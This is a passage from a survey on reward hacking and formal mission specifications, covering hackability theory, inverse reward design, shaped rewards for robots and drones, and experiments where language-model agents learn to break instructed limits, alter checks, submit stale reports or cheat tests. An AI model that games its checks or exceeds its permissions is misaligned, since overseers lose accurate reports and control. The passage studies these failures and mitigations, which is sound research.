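*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines this precisely. It calls the reward used in training the proxy and the one that captures what people want the true reward. The two rewards are hackable if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. This can't happen with at most two sweeps. It can when a third is allowed, because the third sweep raises the proxy from 12 to 14 but lowers the true reward from 6 to 5.

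The pair becomes hackable even with two sweeps if policies may act at random. Compare a drone that always makes one sweep with a drone that makes two sweeps on 70% of flights and none on the rest. The second has a higher average search score, 8.4 against 8, but a lower average value, 4.2 against 5. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

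The proof uses the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the weights set by the reward. Unless two rewards rank policies the same way, some small shift in these frequencies raises one return and lowers the other. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or nearly deterministic, does not prevent this, because small shifts remain possible.

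For a finite set of policies, useful safe proxies do exist. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. Rewarding it for both the attic and the bedroom is safe, but rewarding it only for the attic is unsafe because it would then clean the attic even when it could clean the other two rooms instead. As a rough rule, everything the reward omits should matter less in total than any single thing it includes. A reward that counts sweeps but omits noise that matters as much as ten sweeps breaks this rule.

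Skalse and colleagues say their definition of hackability is arguably too strict, because it counts a pair of policies as evidence even if the loss in true reward is tiny or training would never find those policies. Hackability means that agents could exploit a reward, and experiments are needed to measure how often they do.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more loosely, relative to a base policy such as ordinary human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields a policy with less true reward than the base policy. Suppose a human pilot makes zero, one or two sweeps equally often, for an average value of about 3.7. A drone that makes four sweeps, worth 3, is hacking its reward. Making three sweeps, worth 5, would not count as hacking, although the operator would still prefer two. This definition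 suits an operator who is deciding whether to replace the pilot, but it sets a lower standard than doing what the operator intended.

### The written reward as evidence of intent

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, suggest that the agent should not take its reward literally. They treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, given the environments the designer had in mind. Their central assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in training:

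P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return in training)

Here the true return is the return, measured by the true reward, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment. β is higher for more reliable designers. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the written one.

Suppose that the designer could have written a reward that ignores noise or one that charges 3 per sweep, and wrote the first. Before seeing it, the agent considers it equally likely that noise really costs 0 or 3. What it should conclude depends on the training map:

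- **No houses on the map.** Both rewards lead to the same flights, so a designer might have written either one whatever noise costs. The agent learns nothing and stays at 50%.
- **Houses on the map.** If noise costs 3, the reward that ignores it leads to ten sweeps and a value of −14, while the other leads to two sweeps and a value of 6. With β at 0.2, a designer would write the first only about 2% of the time. If noise costs nothing, the designer would write it about 69% of the time. The agent should now be about 97% sure that noise does not matter.

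When an agent is still unsure of the true reward, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it plan for the worst plausible one, which here leads to two sweeps. Planning for the average noise penalty of 1.5 would lead to three, one too many if the true penalty is 3.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a grid world where a robot must reach a target and should prefer dirt to grass. The training maps contained only dirt, grass and targets, but 5% of each test map was lava, which the written reward did not penalise. A robot that followed the reward literally often drove through the lava, while one that combined inverse reward design with worst-case planning largely avoided it. The method also helped when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements per cell. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into one of the three familiar terrains, the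 literal robot because the classifier could mistake lava for a target, and the other because inverse reward design had to draw its conclusions from behaviour planned on the classifier's output, which is not a linear function of the raw measurements.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that worst-case planning also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, and they expect that an agent will need to ask its designer in such cases. For example, if the drone considers it possible that noise carries a penalty of 10 per sweep, it will make no sweeps, even though houses are an obvious place to look for stranded people. The method also needs a lot of computation, because the agent has to work out what behaviour many alternative rewards would have produced. It also requires the true reward to be, at least approximately, a weighted sum of features that the agent can observe.

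*Inverse Reward Design* used a single training environment, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps the assumption that the agent knows which environment the designer had in mind. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate reward for each of several environments and combines them as separate pieces of evidence. A designer who writes one reward for open forest and another for a village is more likely to remember noise when looking at the village. This method assumes that one reward can serve every environment, but Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a fitting reward in each of several environments and none that fits them all.

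The model of the designer is probably the weakest part. It treats mistakes as random slips that become rarer the more harm they do. But a designer who never thinks about noise will leave it out of every reward, including those written for maps full of houses. The agent would then take the omission as strong evidence that noise does not matter, and make all ten sweeps. The grid-world experiments also used rewards that the researchers generated themselves instead of rewards from real designers.

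## Experiments: agents trained on formal mission specifications

A complete specification is useful only if agents can learn to satisfy it. To test this, researchers assume the written requirements are correct and measure how well trained agents meet them, nearly always in simulation. Early experiments with reward machines, starting in 2018, showed that agents need much less practice on multi-stage tasks when the learning algorithm can use the machine's structure. More recent work studies tasks with many requirements, continuous movement and unreliable sensors.

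### Safety, then target, then comfort

Hierarchical potential-based reward shaping (HPRS, 2024) turns a ranked list of requirements into a reward. The designer sorts the requirements into three classes. Safety requirements must always hold, a single target requirement sets the agent's goal, and comfort requirements should hold as often as possible. In the main example, a car must complete a lap within a time limit without hitting a wall. For comfort, it should keep to the centre of the track, stay between a minimum and a maximum speed, steer gently and change its controls smoothly.

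Each requirement has a score between 0 and 1 in every state. The potential adds up these scores, after multiplying each one by the scores of all requirements in higher classes. With one requirement per class, this gives

Φ = safety + safety × target + safety × target × comfort

Suppose the survey drone's safety score is 1 outside zone N and 0 inside it, its target score is the fraction of the plan it has completed, and its comfort score measures how smoothly it flies. Changing from very jerky to perfectly smooth flight adds 0.1 to the potential when the drone is 10% of the way through the plan, and 0.9 when it is 90% through. Inside N the potential is 0, however smoothly the drone flies. With fixed weights, smooth flight would add the same amount even if the drone had made no progress.

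The agent receives a sparse reward for reaching the target, plus the changes in this potential as an extra reward. The proof that the extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged assumes undiscounted returns. The experiments used a discount factor of 0.99, so the proof does not strictly cover them.

HPRS was tested on eight simulated tasks, each with five to seven requirements. Ten agents were trained for each combination of task and reward type, and each agent was run 50 times. The table gives the percentage of runs that met all the safety requirements, followed by the percentage that also reached the target. "Equal weights" means a plain sum of the requirements' scores, and "whole-run score" means the robustness score of the entire run.

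| Task | HPRS | Hand-written reward | Equal weights | Whole-run score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart balancing a pole, with an obstacle | 92 / 87 | 87 / 78 | 94 / 90 | 31 / 0 |
| Lunar lander, with an obstacle | 91 / 91 | 98 / 72 | 91 / 91 | 92 / 0 |
| Two-legged walker, flat ground | 96 / 96 | 99 / 99 | 40 / 40 | 96 / 45 |
| Two-legged walker, rough ground | 85 / 85 | 84 / 29 | 7 / 3 | 98 / 0 |
| Car driving a lap | 97 / 73 | 74 / 74 | 99 / 69 | 38 / 32 |
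| Car following another | 100 / 99 | 97 / 97 | 74 / 73 | 94 / 12 |
| Four-legged robot | 90 / 90 | 96 / 96 | 85 / 73 | 97 / 0 |
| Humanoid robot | 99 / 74 | 99 / 99 | 88 / 0 | 99 / 0 |

HPRS completed the task safely more often than the hand-written reward in four cases and less often in the other four. Compared with that reward, it did best on rough ground and worst with the humanoid. This is a good result for an automatic method, since experts had written the rewards it was compared with, and the developers had tuned the learning algorithm's settings on those rewards for at least some of the tasks. However, the developers had to re-implement the rival automatic methods themselves.

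HPRS puts safety first but does not enforce it as a hard constraint. The walker trained with HPRS broke its safety requirement in 15% of runs on rough ground, and the lander broke one of its safety requirements in 9% of runs. An operator who needs a safety guarantee would still have to add a shield.

Agents trained on the whole-run score did badly, as the theory predicts for a reward that reflects only the worst moment and arrives only at the end. The humanoid stayed safe in 99% of runs but never reached its target. A variant that scores a sliding window of recent steps gives more frequent feedback, but agents trained on it reached the target safely only in the lunar lander task, where they did so in 49% of runs.

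Fixed weights worked well on some tasks and failed completely on others. They slightly outperformed HPRS on the cart task, where the cart must let the pole tip over to pass under the obstacle. Results were also sensitive to the choice of weights. When the developers gave each class half the weight of the one before it, so that safety counted most, the four-legged robot's rate of safe completion fell from 73% to 7%.

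Comfort was low under every reward. Cars trained with HPRS met the comfort requirements about 45% of the time on average in the laps they completed safely, compared with 27% for the hand-written reward. Removing the comfort requirements from training made behaviour less comfortable, which suggests that they have some effect even when ranked last.

### Small race cars

The developers also moved two of the driving policies to F1TENTH cars, which are one-tenth scale and carry a laser scanner and a small onboard computer. They built tracks in their laboratory, mapped them, and imported the maps into the simulator. During training, they randomly varied the strength of the steering and motor response, the top speed (between 3.5 and 4 metres per second) and the noise in the speed sensor, so that the policies would not depend on one exact model of the car.

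One car drove a full lap and another followed a lead car at a safe distance. This shows that a policy trained on a ranked specification can run on real hardware without further training. The drives are little evidence of reliability, because the developers reported video and a plotted path but no success rate. Each car also drove on a track that the policy had already practised on in simulation, whereas a survey drone can rarely practise on an exact copy of the fire it will fly over.

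### Graded monitors

HPRS needs requirements that fit its three classes, whereas Adalat and Belardinelli can use arbitrary temporal-logic formulas. At each step, their monitors compute a reward based on how fully the agent currently satisfies the formula. In 12 simulated environments, they compared these graded rewards with rewards from Boolean monitors, which only distinguish true from false, and with hand-written rewards. They trained 10 agents per reward in the six environments with continuous movement and 500 per reward in the six grid worlds.

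The graded monitors did better than the Boolean ones in 11 environments but worse than the hand-written rewards in 9. The researchers measured performance by "task completion", a score between 0 and 1 that they defined for each environment. For the two-legged walker, the score is the average of how upright the robot is and how close its speed is to a chosen value. The researchers averaged the scores over the whole of training, so the results include early runs, before the agent had learned anything, and don't measure how often the trained agent satisfies the formula.

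The largest gain came on a task in which a two-part pendulum has to swing its tip up to a given height. Completion was 4.8% with the Boolean monitor, 94.8% with the graded one and 99.1% with the hand-written reward. But the graded specification also rewarded upward speed and gave the goal a larger weight, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from grading.

In some of the grid worlds, Adalat and Belardinelli kept true-or-false propositions even in the graded monitor because they found that grading by distance to the goal encouraged agents to explore unproductive areas near obstacles. The same could happen to the survey drone if zone N lay between A and B. A grade based on straight-line distance to B would draw the drone to the edge of N and then penalise it for starting a detour.

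### Agents that stop halfway

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues use short signal-temporal-logic formulas as the events in a hand-written reward machine. They tested this method on three simulated problems. In the first, an agent has to pick up a key and then open a door, on grids from 6 to 12 cells wide. For each grid size, they trained five agents with the reward machine and five with the environment's ordinary reward, all using the same learning algorithm (PPO).

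On the largest grid, agents with the machine earned an average reward of 0.98 and took 27 steps per run, while ordinary agents without it earned 0.20 and took 926. Since a quick success earns nearly 1 and a failure earns 0, the lower average suggests that one of the five ordinary agents succeeded. But the ordinary agents did about as badly on the smallest grid as on the largest, and perfectly well on the second smallest, so five runs are too few to establish how difficulty grows with size. The ordinary agents also lacked the machine's intermediate reward and its record of progress, so without a comparison against a plain reward machine, the experiment does not show what the signal temporal logic added.

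The second problem gives clearer evidence. A cart balancing a pole has to visit region A, then move to region B and stay there. It earns a reward of 1 per step for keeping the pole up, 2 per step once it has reached A, and 10 per step in B. Some of the ten trained agents went to A and stayed there, collecting about 800 in total, while successful agents collected about 3,000.

The drone that circled A for an endless bonus was following the best policy under its reward, but these agents would have earned far more by going on to B. Moving away from A risks dropping the pole, and an agent that has never reached B has no experience of the larger reward.

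Gómez Ruiz and colleagues fixed this with a second machine that ends the run if the cart stays on A's side of the track for 300 steps, starting between steps 100 and 200. All ten agents then learned the full task. This works because the designers had seen how the agents got stuck and could describe it in a formula. It could cause problems in missions where the agent should sometimes wait, as when the survey drone holds its position until the smoke clears.

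Their third problem, motorway driving, combines avoiding collisions, going fast and preferring the right-hand lane. Their training curves show that changing the penalty for staying out of the right-hand lane changes how often the trained car satisfies the lane formula. The designer still had to choose the size of the reward or penalty for each event, even though every event was defined in logic.

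### The detector behind "A photographed"

In all these experiments, software could read from the simulator whether an event had happened. A real drone has to work out from its camera images whether it has photographed site A, and it can get this wrong. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of such errors in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*. Their agents received correct rewards during training but had to track their own progress through the reward machine with an imperfect event detector, much as a drone would if it trained in a simulator and then flew with a real camera.

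The experiments compared three ways to track progress. The simplest takes a yes-or-no answer from the detector at each step and advances the machine accordingly. The second takes a probability at each step and combines them as if they were independent. The third trains a model to estimate the machine's state directly from everything the agent has observed so far.

Li and colleagues tested agents on four problems: digging for gold, driving past a traffic light, cleaning a kitchen, and steering a robot car to a pillar of a named colour. Each problem had eight training runs. An agent with access to the true labels served as the upper benchmark. An agent with a memory of past observations but no reward machine made little progress on any problem. The agents that estimated the reward machine's state from the whole history came close to the upper benchmark on all four. The results are reported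 as learning curves, not satisfaction rates, so they can't be compared directly with the rates for HPRS.

The two simpler methods sometimes failed in ways that an operator would find alarming:

- With yes-or-no answers, the car often reversed through a red light. Its camera faced forwards, so it could not see the light when reversing, and the method had no way to represent that uncertainty.
- With the same method, the mining robot dug at a spot that its detector rated 60% likely to hold gold, treated the gold as found and went straight to the depot. The spot held worthless pyrite.
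- With independent probabilities, the cleaning robot often stayed in the entrance hall. Each chore had some chance of being done already, and the robot's estimate of that chance rose with every step it waited.

The last failure comes from treating repeated pictures as independent. Suppose the survey drone photographs site A through smoke, and its detector gives a 30% chance that the picture is usable. If the drone takes k pictures and treats them as independent, the estimated chance that at least one is usable is 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is 97% after 10 pictures. But the same smoke is in every picture, so if the first is useless, the others probably are too, and the true chance may still be about 30%. A drone could therefore get credit for completing its task just by photographing the site repeatedly.

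Treating the probabilities as independent also makes errors hard to undo. Once the drone estimates a 50% chance that it has photographed A, the estimate can never fall below that, because the machine has no transition back from "A photographed". Even if a clear view later showed that the camera had been pointed at the wrong clearing, this method could not use that evidence.

Detector errors did less damage when the agent could act to reduce them. In the colour task, all three methods produced effective policies, even though the two simpler ones estimated progress poorly on random runs. Detections were most uncertain when the car was near the threshold distance for reaching a pillar, and the car could resolve this uncertainty by driving closer. A drone can sometimes do the same by taking a second photograph from another angle.

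The whole-history method requires someone to label examples with the correct state of that particular machine. Li and colleagues used 2,000 labelled runs per problem in the three larger environments. In the traffic and kitchen tasks, they also kept retraining the detectors on fresh, correctly labelled data while the agent learned, which would be harder during real missions. For the simpler methods, they also tried replacing the purpose-built detector with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, on images from the traffic task without any special training. The resulting estimates of progress were nearly as accurate as those made with the purpose-built detector, but they tested GPT-4o only on recorded runs.

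### Learning the labels from reward

Another approach is to learn the detector without labels. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) jointly trains a network that recognises symbols in raw observations and an automaton that predicts the reward from those symbols. The policy receives the automaton's estimated state as an extra input. Nobody has to supply a detector or a formula, though the experiments assumed that the designer knew the correct number of symbols.

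Dewidar and Umili tested the method in a small navigation world, where the agent had to visit items, sometimes in a fixed order and sometimes while avoiding others. The agent observed either its coordinates or an image. Over five runs per task, the method generally earned more reward than agents with an ordinary recurrent network, which carries information from step to step. The gap was widest on tasks with something to avoid. Dewidar and Umili attribute this to the immediate penalty for each violation, which makes it easier for the agent to learn what caused the penalty.

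The learned symbols mean only whatever helps to predict the reward, which is a problem for mission plans. If the training reward treats a photograph of smoke as a photograph of A, the learned detector will too. The method removes the need to write a detector for the agent, but a source with access to the ground truth must still issue correct rewards. Li and colleagues leave the problem of training without correct rewards to future work.

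### From an instruction to a flight

Operators write instructions in ordinary language, so errors can arise before training or planning begins. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (Ping, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that flies a drone according to a written instruction. A translator turns the instruction into a formula in signal temporal logic, and an optimiser computes a path from the formula, a map and a simple model of the drone's motion. Only the translator is trained, so the flight involves no reward and no learned flying policy.

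The translator is a small language model with half a billion parameters. It learned first from 20,000 sentence-formula pairs, with step-by-step reasoning added by a larger model, and then through reinforcement learning. Its reward had four parts: including the reasoning in the right format, the reasoning's length up to a maximum, valid syntax, and similarity to the correct formula. The similarity measure counts matching runs of symbols, so a formula that omitted the "not" from "always not in N" would still score well on it.

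The final, stricter test required an exact match after standardising the notation. On 4,000 unseen sentences, the translator got 98.0% right, against 94.8% for a model 26 times its size and 93.3% for the same small model without the reasoning steps. It still got about 80 formulas wrong. The test also measures agreement with the dataset's formulas, which may differ from what a particular operator means.

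In one of the worked examples, the drone's instruction is to reach a goal and visit one of two intermediate targets "along the way". The resulting formula requires the drone to reach the goal at some time and one of the targets at some time, but it does not fix the order. The optimiser's path happened to visit a target first, but flying to the goal and then to a target would also have satisfied the formula.

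### Repairing an impossible plan

A correct translation can still ask for something the drone cannot do. When the optimiser finds no valid path, the system repairs the specification in four steps:

1. The optimiser identifies a smallest set of constraints that cannot all hold together.
2. Software traces those constraints back to the parts of the formula they came from.
3. For each conflict, a language model decides whether to relax the timing or the task's spatial condition. Obstacles and no-fly zones are never among the options.
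4. The optimiser works out how far to relax the condition, with a penalty for every change, and plans again.

Ping and colleagues demonstrate this in a simulated area 100 metres square. The drone must reach a goal within 20 seconds, but an obstacle blocks the direct path. The drone's top speed is 5 metres per second, so it cannot fly around the obstacle in time. The system extends the deadline to 30 seconds without changing the goal or the obstacle.

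This repair is sensible if the deadline was a rough preference. If the drone were carrying a defibrillator, the operator might want to send someone else instead, but the procedure has no step for asking. It also protects only the conditions that someone has labelled safety-critical, so the survey drone's 20% battery reserve could be relaxed unless it had that label. The repair would not help with smoke over site A unless the model included the smoke, because the optimiser would still plan a path to the site even though the camera could see nothing there.

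Ping and colleagues also tested the system outdoors on a DJI Matrice 300, a commercial quadrotor. They told it to search three rescue areas within 60 seconds while avoiding all five no-fly zones. Computers on the ground translated the instruction and planned the path. The drone finished in time, stayed out of the zones, detected a person waiting for rescue, and reported the person's location to the operator. Ping and colleagues describe only one flight, which did not involve a repair, so the only evidence for repair is the simulated example.

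### What simulated success rates can and cannot show

In simulation, researchers can test a reward's effect by keeping everything else the same. When two simulated walkers train with the same algorithm on the same rough ground, and one reaches the target safely in 85% of runs and the other in 29%, the reward is very likely the reason. The simulator also provides the true state, such as whether a kitchen is clean or a traffic light was red, so researchers can tell whether a failure came from the policy or the detector. Running either test with real drones would take many flights and probably cause several crashes.

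Estimating the risk of a particular mission is much harder. An operator flies one trained policy, and each policy in the HPRS experiments had 50 test runs. Even if a policy passed all 50, its true failure rate could be as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level. Pooling the runs of ten agents gives a more precise estimate for the training method, but not for the agent the operator flies. More runs would narrow the estimate only for the winds, sensors and obstacles that the simulator includes.

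More runs would not expose an omission in the specification either. In the outdoor flight, the formula for "search" required the drone to be inside each rescue area at some moment within 60 seconds. A drone that flew through one corner of each area in that time, without looking for anyone, would pass every run.

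## Experiments: agents whose reward conflicts with their instructions

The agents in the previous section trained on rewards derived from the specification. Many other agents train on a measure of output, such as a score or the value of finished jobs, and receive their rules separately, as instructions that do not affect the reward. The survey drone was in a similar position when the penalty for entering zone N was so small that a shortcut was worth about 31 and the lawful route about 13.

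### A boat, a merging car and a coin

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known early case, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress towards the finish. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire and hitting other boats, yet scored on average 20% more than human players.

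Language-model agents can learn a similar loop. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on a boat race in a small grid. The agents learned to step on and off a single arrow tile. At the two largest sizes, this earned a reward of about 22, while a hidden score for completing laps ended near 0. Laps would have earned a reward of about 50, so these agents had settled early on a policy that was poor even under their own reward, like the cart that stayed in region A.

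The prompts did not mention laps. When Çağatan and Zhao told a larger, untrained model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, still below the 48 that a reasoning version of the model reached without that instruction.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied such failures more systematically. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated problems (traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game), trained agents on them, and scored the agents on the intended, or true, reward. With five of the nine faulty rewards, more capable agents did worse on the true reward. In four of those five cases, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size.

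In one traffic problem, the goal was short journeys, but the agents were rewarded for high average speed. Agents with small networks let a car merge onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. This raised the average speed, because most of the cars were already on the motorway, but left the stopped car's passengers stuck. Tests on small networks would not have revealed the problem. Checking that the faulty and true rewards usually rise together would not have revealed it either, because in most cases they were positively correlated. The other four faulty rewards did not cause this kind of harm, which fits the theory that an omission is serious only under certain conditions.

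Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, observed a similar reversal during the training of one 14-billion-parameter coding model. The model's reward came from an incomplete set of tests that it could cheat, for example by returning an object that counts as equal to any answer. Its pass rate on these tests rose to 86%. On a complete set not used in training, its pass rate peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. Stopping then would have produced a much better model, but only someone with the complete tests could have known that.

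An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a platform game that rewarded only collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ran past it to the end. Unlike the boat, this agent had a good reward but scored badly on it. Similarly, a survey drone with a good reward for finding people might learn to follow roads if the stranded people in every simulated fire were beside a road.

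Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. The levels already varied in layout and obstacles, but the coin had always been at the end.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) suggests changing the training objective as well. It uses regret, the gap between the best possible return in an environment and the agent's return. Ordinary training maximises the average return, so failing in a few unusual environments lowers the average only slightly. Minimising the largest expected regret gives those environments much more weight. The paper proves that an agent can learn the wrong goal under approximate versions of the usual objective but not under the regret-based one. In grid worlds, regret-based methods were more robust, although they did not always find the policy that the proof describes. The designer of the drone's simulator would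 still have to include some people far from roads.

On its alignment blog, OpenAI discusses another goal that an agent might learn by mistake, which is to satisfy whatever grades it. Such an agent could look correct throughout training and then change its behaviour when it expects a different grader.

### Tasks in which breaking a rule pays

None of those agents had instructions that forbade what they learned to do. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks with such instructions for language-model agents. In the main task, the API task, an agent completes jobs by computing locally or by sending requests to an outside service. Its work order limits the total number of requests, but the software lets it send more. The reward is the value of the jobs the agent actually completes, so it measures useful work accurately, unlike the boat's score.

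Shen keeps a conflict task only after certifying two properties:

- **The agent can comply.** At least one run follows every rule, meets the basic goal and scores no less than a baseline set beforehand.
- **Some violation earns more.** The best run that breaks a rule scores strictly higher than the best run that follows them all.

Software certifies the first property by completing the task within the rules, using the same tools as the agent. It certifies the second by calculating an upper limit on what any compliant run could score, then carrying out a run that breaks the rules and scores above this limit, so it doesn't need to find the best compliant run. The survey drone's choice between 13 and 31 has both properties.

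The agent was Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters. The training method, GRPO, has the agent attempt the same task several times and makes the actions in attempts that score above average more likely. Suppose seven of eight attempts stay within the limit and score 0.7, while one exceeds it and scores 0.9. The average is 0.725, so the update makes the violation more likely.

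Shen measured the task reward, the real work done, and whether the agent committed any violation during the run, including one it later corrected. A violation counts as profitable only if the run scored more than any compliant run could have. A safe completion is a run that finishes the task without any violation.

### How quickly agents learned the violations

Training on task reward alone taught the agent to break rules stated in its instructions. On nine API tasks, it committed no violations in 36 attempts before training and profitable violations in 32 of 36 attempts afterward.

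Shen then varied how many training tasks contained a conflict. Two agents trained on the same 64 underlying tasks, but the first agent faced a conflict in a quarter of them and the second in all of them. On new API tasks with a tight limit, the first agent committed profitable violations in 18.8% of attempts and the second in 81.3%. With a generous limit, they completed almost the same share of the available work (.999 and .983), so an ordinary performance test would have shown little difference between them.

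Mixing in ordinary tasks delayed the violations but did not prevent them. When training continued on the mixture in which a quarter of the tasks contained a conflict, the violation rate on the API task reached 97.9% after 128 updates. That run used 256 different tasks, about 64 of which would have contained a conflict, as many as the all-conflict agent met in the shorter comparison. The number of conflicts an agent meets may therefore matter more than their share of the training data, although the experiment did not separate the two.

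In a software-repair task, the reward was based on a report instead of a measurement of the work, so the agent could raise its score by changing the checks or submitting an outdated report. Violations that raised the score increased from 1 of 48 attempts to all 48. Even in the version with wider permissions, the average amount of repair fell from .926 to .208.

### A penalty for any violation

To fix this, Shen subtracted 1 from the reward if the run's history contained any violation. As with the penalty for entering zone N, this changes the best policy only if the penalty exceeds the gain from the violation. In the example of eight attempts, the violating one now scores −0.1 and the average drops to 0.6, so the update favours the seven compliant attempts. However, the penalty is the same for one excess request as for twenty, so an agent that has gone over the limit by mistake loses nothing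 more by continuing.

To test the penalty, Shen gave agents the same 24 API tasks under a tight limit and a generous one, with two attempts at each:

| Measure | Before training | Task reward only | Task reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe completion, tight limit | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Any violation, tight limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Profitable violations, tight limit | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
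| Real work, tight limit | .675 | .908 | .689 |
| Real work, generous limit | .834 | .999 | .965 |

All three agents met the minimum goal in every attempt under the tight limit. The penalised agent also used extra permission when it was given some, so it had not simply learned to avoid outside requests.

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) independently found much the same effect in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Agents trained only on outcomes broke procedural rules in nearly every run. Adding penalties almost eliminated violations without reducing success, though the full method also included credit for required steps and a few demonstrations of compliant behaviour. When Li and Shi used a penalty with no outcome reward, success fell to zero in every training run because the easiest way to avoid violations was to do nothing.

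### What the lost work means

Under the tight limit, real work fell from .908 with task reward alone to .689 with the penalty, a drop of about a quarter. Part of the .908 came from requests that the agent had no permission to make, so comparing the two agents on output alone is misleading. The penalised agent did slightly more work than the original model (.689 against .675) and broke the limit far less often.

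In one pair of runs with the same jobs, the penalised agent made 9 requests and completed 70.8% of the work under the tight limit, but made 17 requests and completed all of it under a generous limit. The agent could have done the remaining work in the first run, but the tight limit did not permit it.

The results under the generous limit also give a rough estimate of how much the penalty reduces lawful work. The agents completed .999 without the penalty and .965 with it, a difference of .034. If the penalty reduced lawful work by about as much under the tight limit, only about .03 of the missing .22 was work the agent was allowed to do. This estimate could easily be wrong, because choosing the best jobs for a few requests takes a different skill from completing them all. A proper comparison would measure each run against the most work possible within its limit.

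Whether the unauthorised part is a real loss depends on the rule. Missing the photographs that the survey drone could have taken by crossing zone N is no loss if rescue helicopters use the zone, but it is a real loss if someone drew the zone too large. In that case, the remedy is to redraw the zone rather than weaken the penalty.

Other methods can reduce utility more. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026), compliance training cut a different 4-billion-parameter model's violating runs from 37.3% to 10.2%, but it also lowered the model's utility score from 48.6% to 38.0%. This loss is not inevitable, since one part of the method improved every measure when used alone.

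### Rules that change during the task

Shen also tested agents on tasks unlike those in training. An agent had to produce a data file or program and publish it with a valid test report and approval. Partway through, the owner changed the test rule and later the terms of approval. The work was still correct, but the old test report and approval were no longer valid. A survey drone would face a similar problem if the airspace authority enlarged zone N during the flight.

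On 32 such tasks, the safe completion rate was 53.1% for the agent trained on task reward alone and 89.1% for the one trained with the penalty, although both had trained only on resource limits. The rate was 67.2% for the model before training, so training on task reward alone had reduced safe completion on tasks the model had never practised. All three did all the real work, so compliance did not reduce output here.

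The penalty helped less when permission to use an outside service also changed during the task. Safe completion was then 45.3% without the penalty and 56.3% with it. The penalised agent still broke a rule in more than 40% of its attempts, even though its instructions stated every requirement.

### Undoing a learned violation

Starting the penalty late was much less effective. Shen took an agent that had already learned to break the rules and continued its training with and without the penalty. On the API task, 44 of 48 attempts contained a violation without the penalty, and 34 of 48 with it.

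GRPO may partly explain this, because it compares each attempt's score with the group average. If all eight attempts at a task break a rule, the penalty lowers every score and the average by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The update then favours whichever attempt got the most work done. The agent needs at least an occasional compliant attempt to learn from, which is why Li and Shi provided a few demonstrations early in training.

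An agent can also retain a learned shortcut while its violation rate is low. Beigi and colleagues trained a coding model that was cheating on its tests in 40% of attempts, switching its reward to the complete tests. Cheating fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. After 80 steps, they restored the flawed tests, and cheating returned to 25% within 22 steps. It had taken 164 steps to reach that rate the first time. A drone retrained after a violation may therefore relearn the shortcut faster than it first learned it.

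### From built tasks to field systems

Shen selected the conflict tasks because breaking a rule in them increases the reward, so the violation rates do not measure how often real training creates such conflicts. Shen expects them to be common in real training data but did not test this.

Golechha, Black and Bloom's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* follows up a 2025 experiment at the AI company Anthropic, in which models learned to exploit flaws in the company's production training environments and then misbehaved in other ways. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from a developer of coding agents, reports a related problem. Reinforcement learning tended to make the developer's models forget constraints in their instructions, and more than half of agentic tasks earned no reward because the model broke one. These violations show that agents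 can also become worse at following instructions when breaking them earns no reward.

Model size is another uncertainty, because Shen trained a single small model and did not test whether larger ones pick up more violations. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two much larger related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and associates reinforcement learning with substantially more exploitation of flawed tasks. This suggests that larger models have the problem too, but it gives no reason to expect them to match Shen's percentages. Shen's comparisons also used only one trained agent per condition, so repeated attempts measure that agent's behavior but not how much results would vary between training runs.

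Field systems also rarely have such exact checks. Software can count requests without error, and it can compare a drone's position with the boundary of N fairly reliably. A proper search is much harder to check, as the formula for the outdoor rescue flight showed, and an agent can learn to exploit a weak check. *LIFT* (2026) describes a model whose reward came from a checker that tested whether each answer met listed constraints but not whether it addressed the question. The median answer shrank from 114 words to 18, and some nonsensical answers received full marks.

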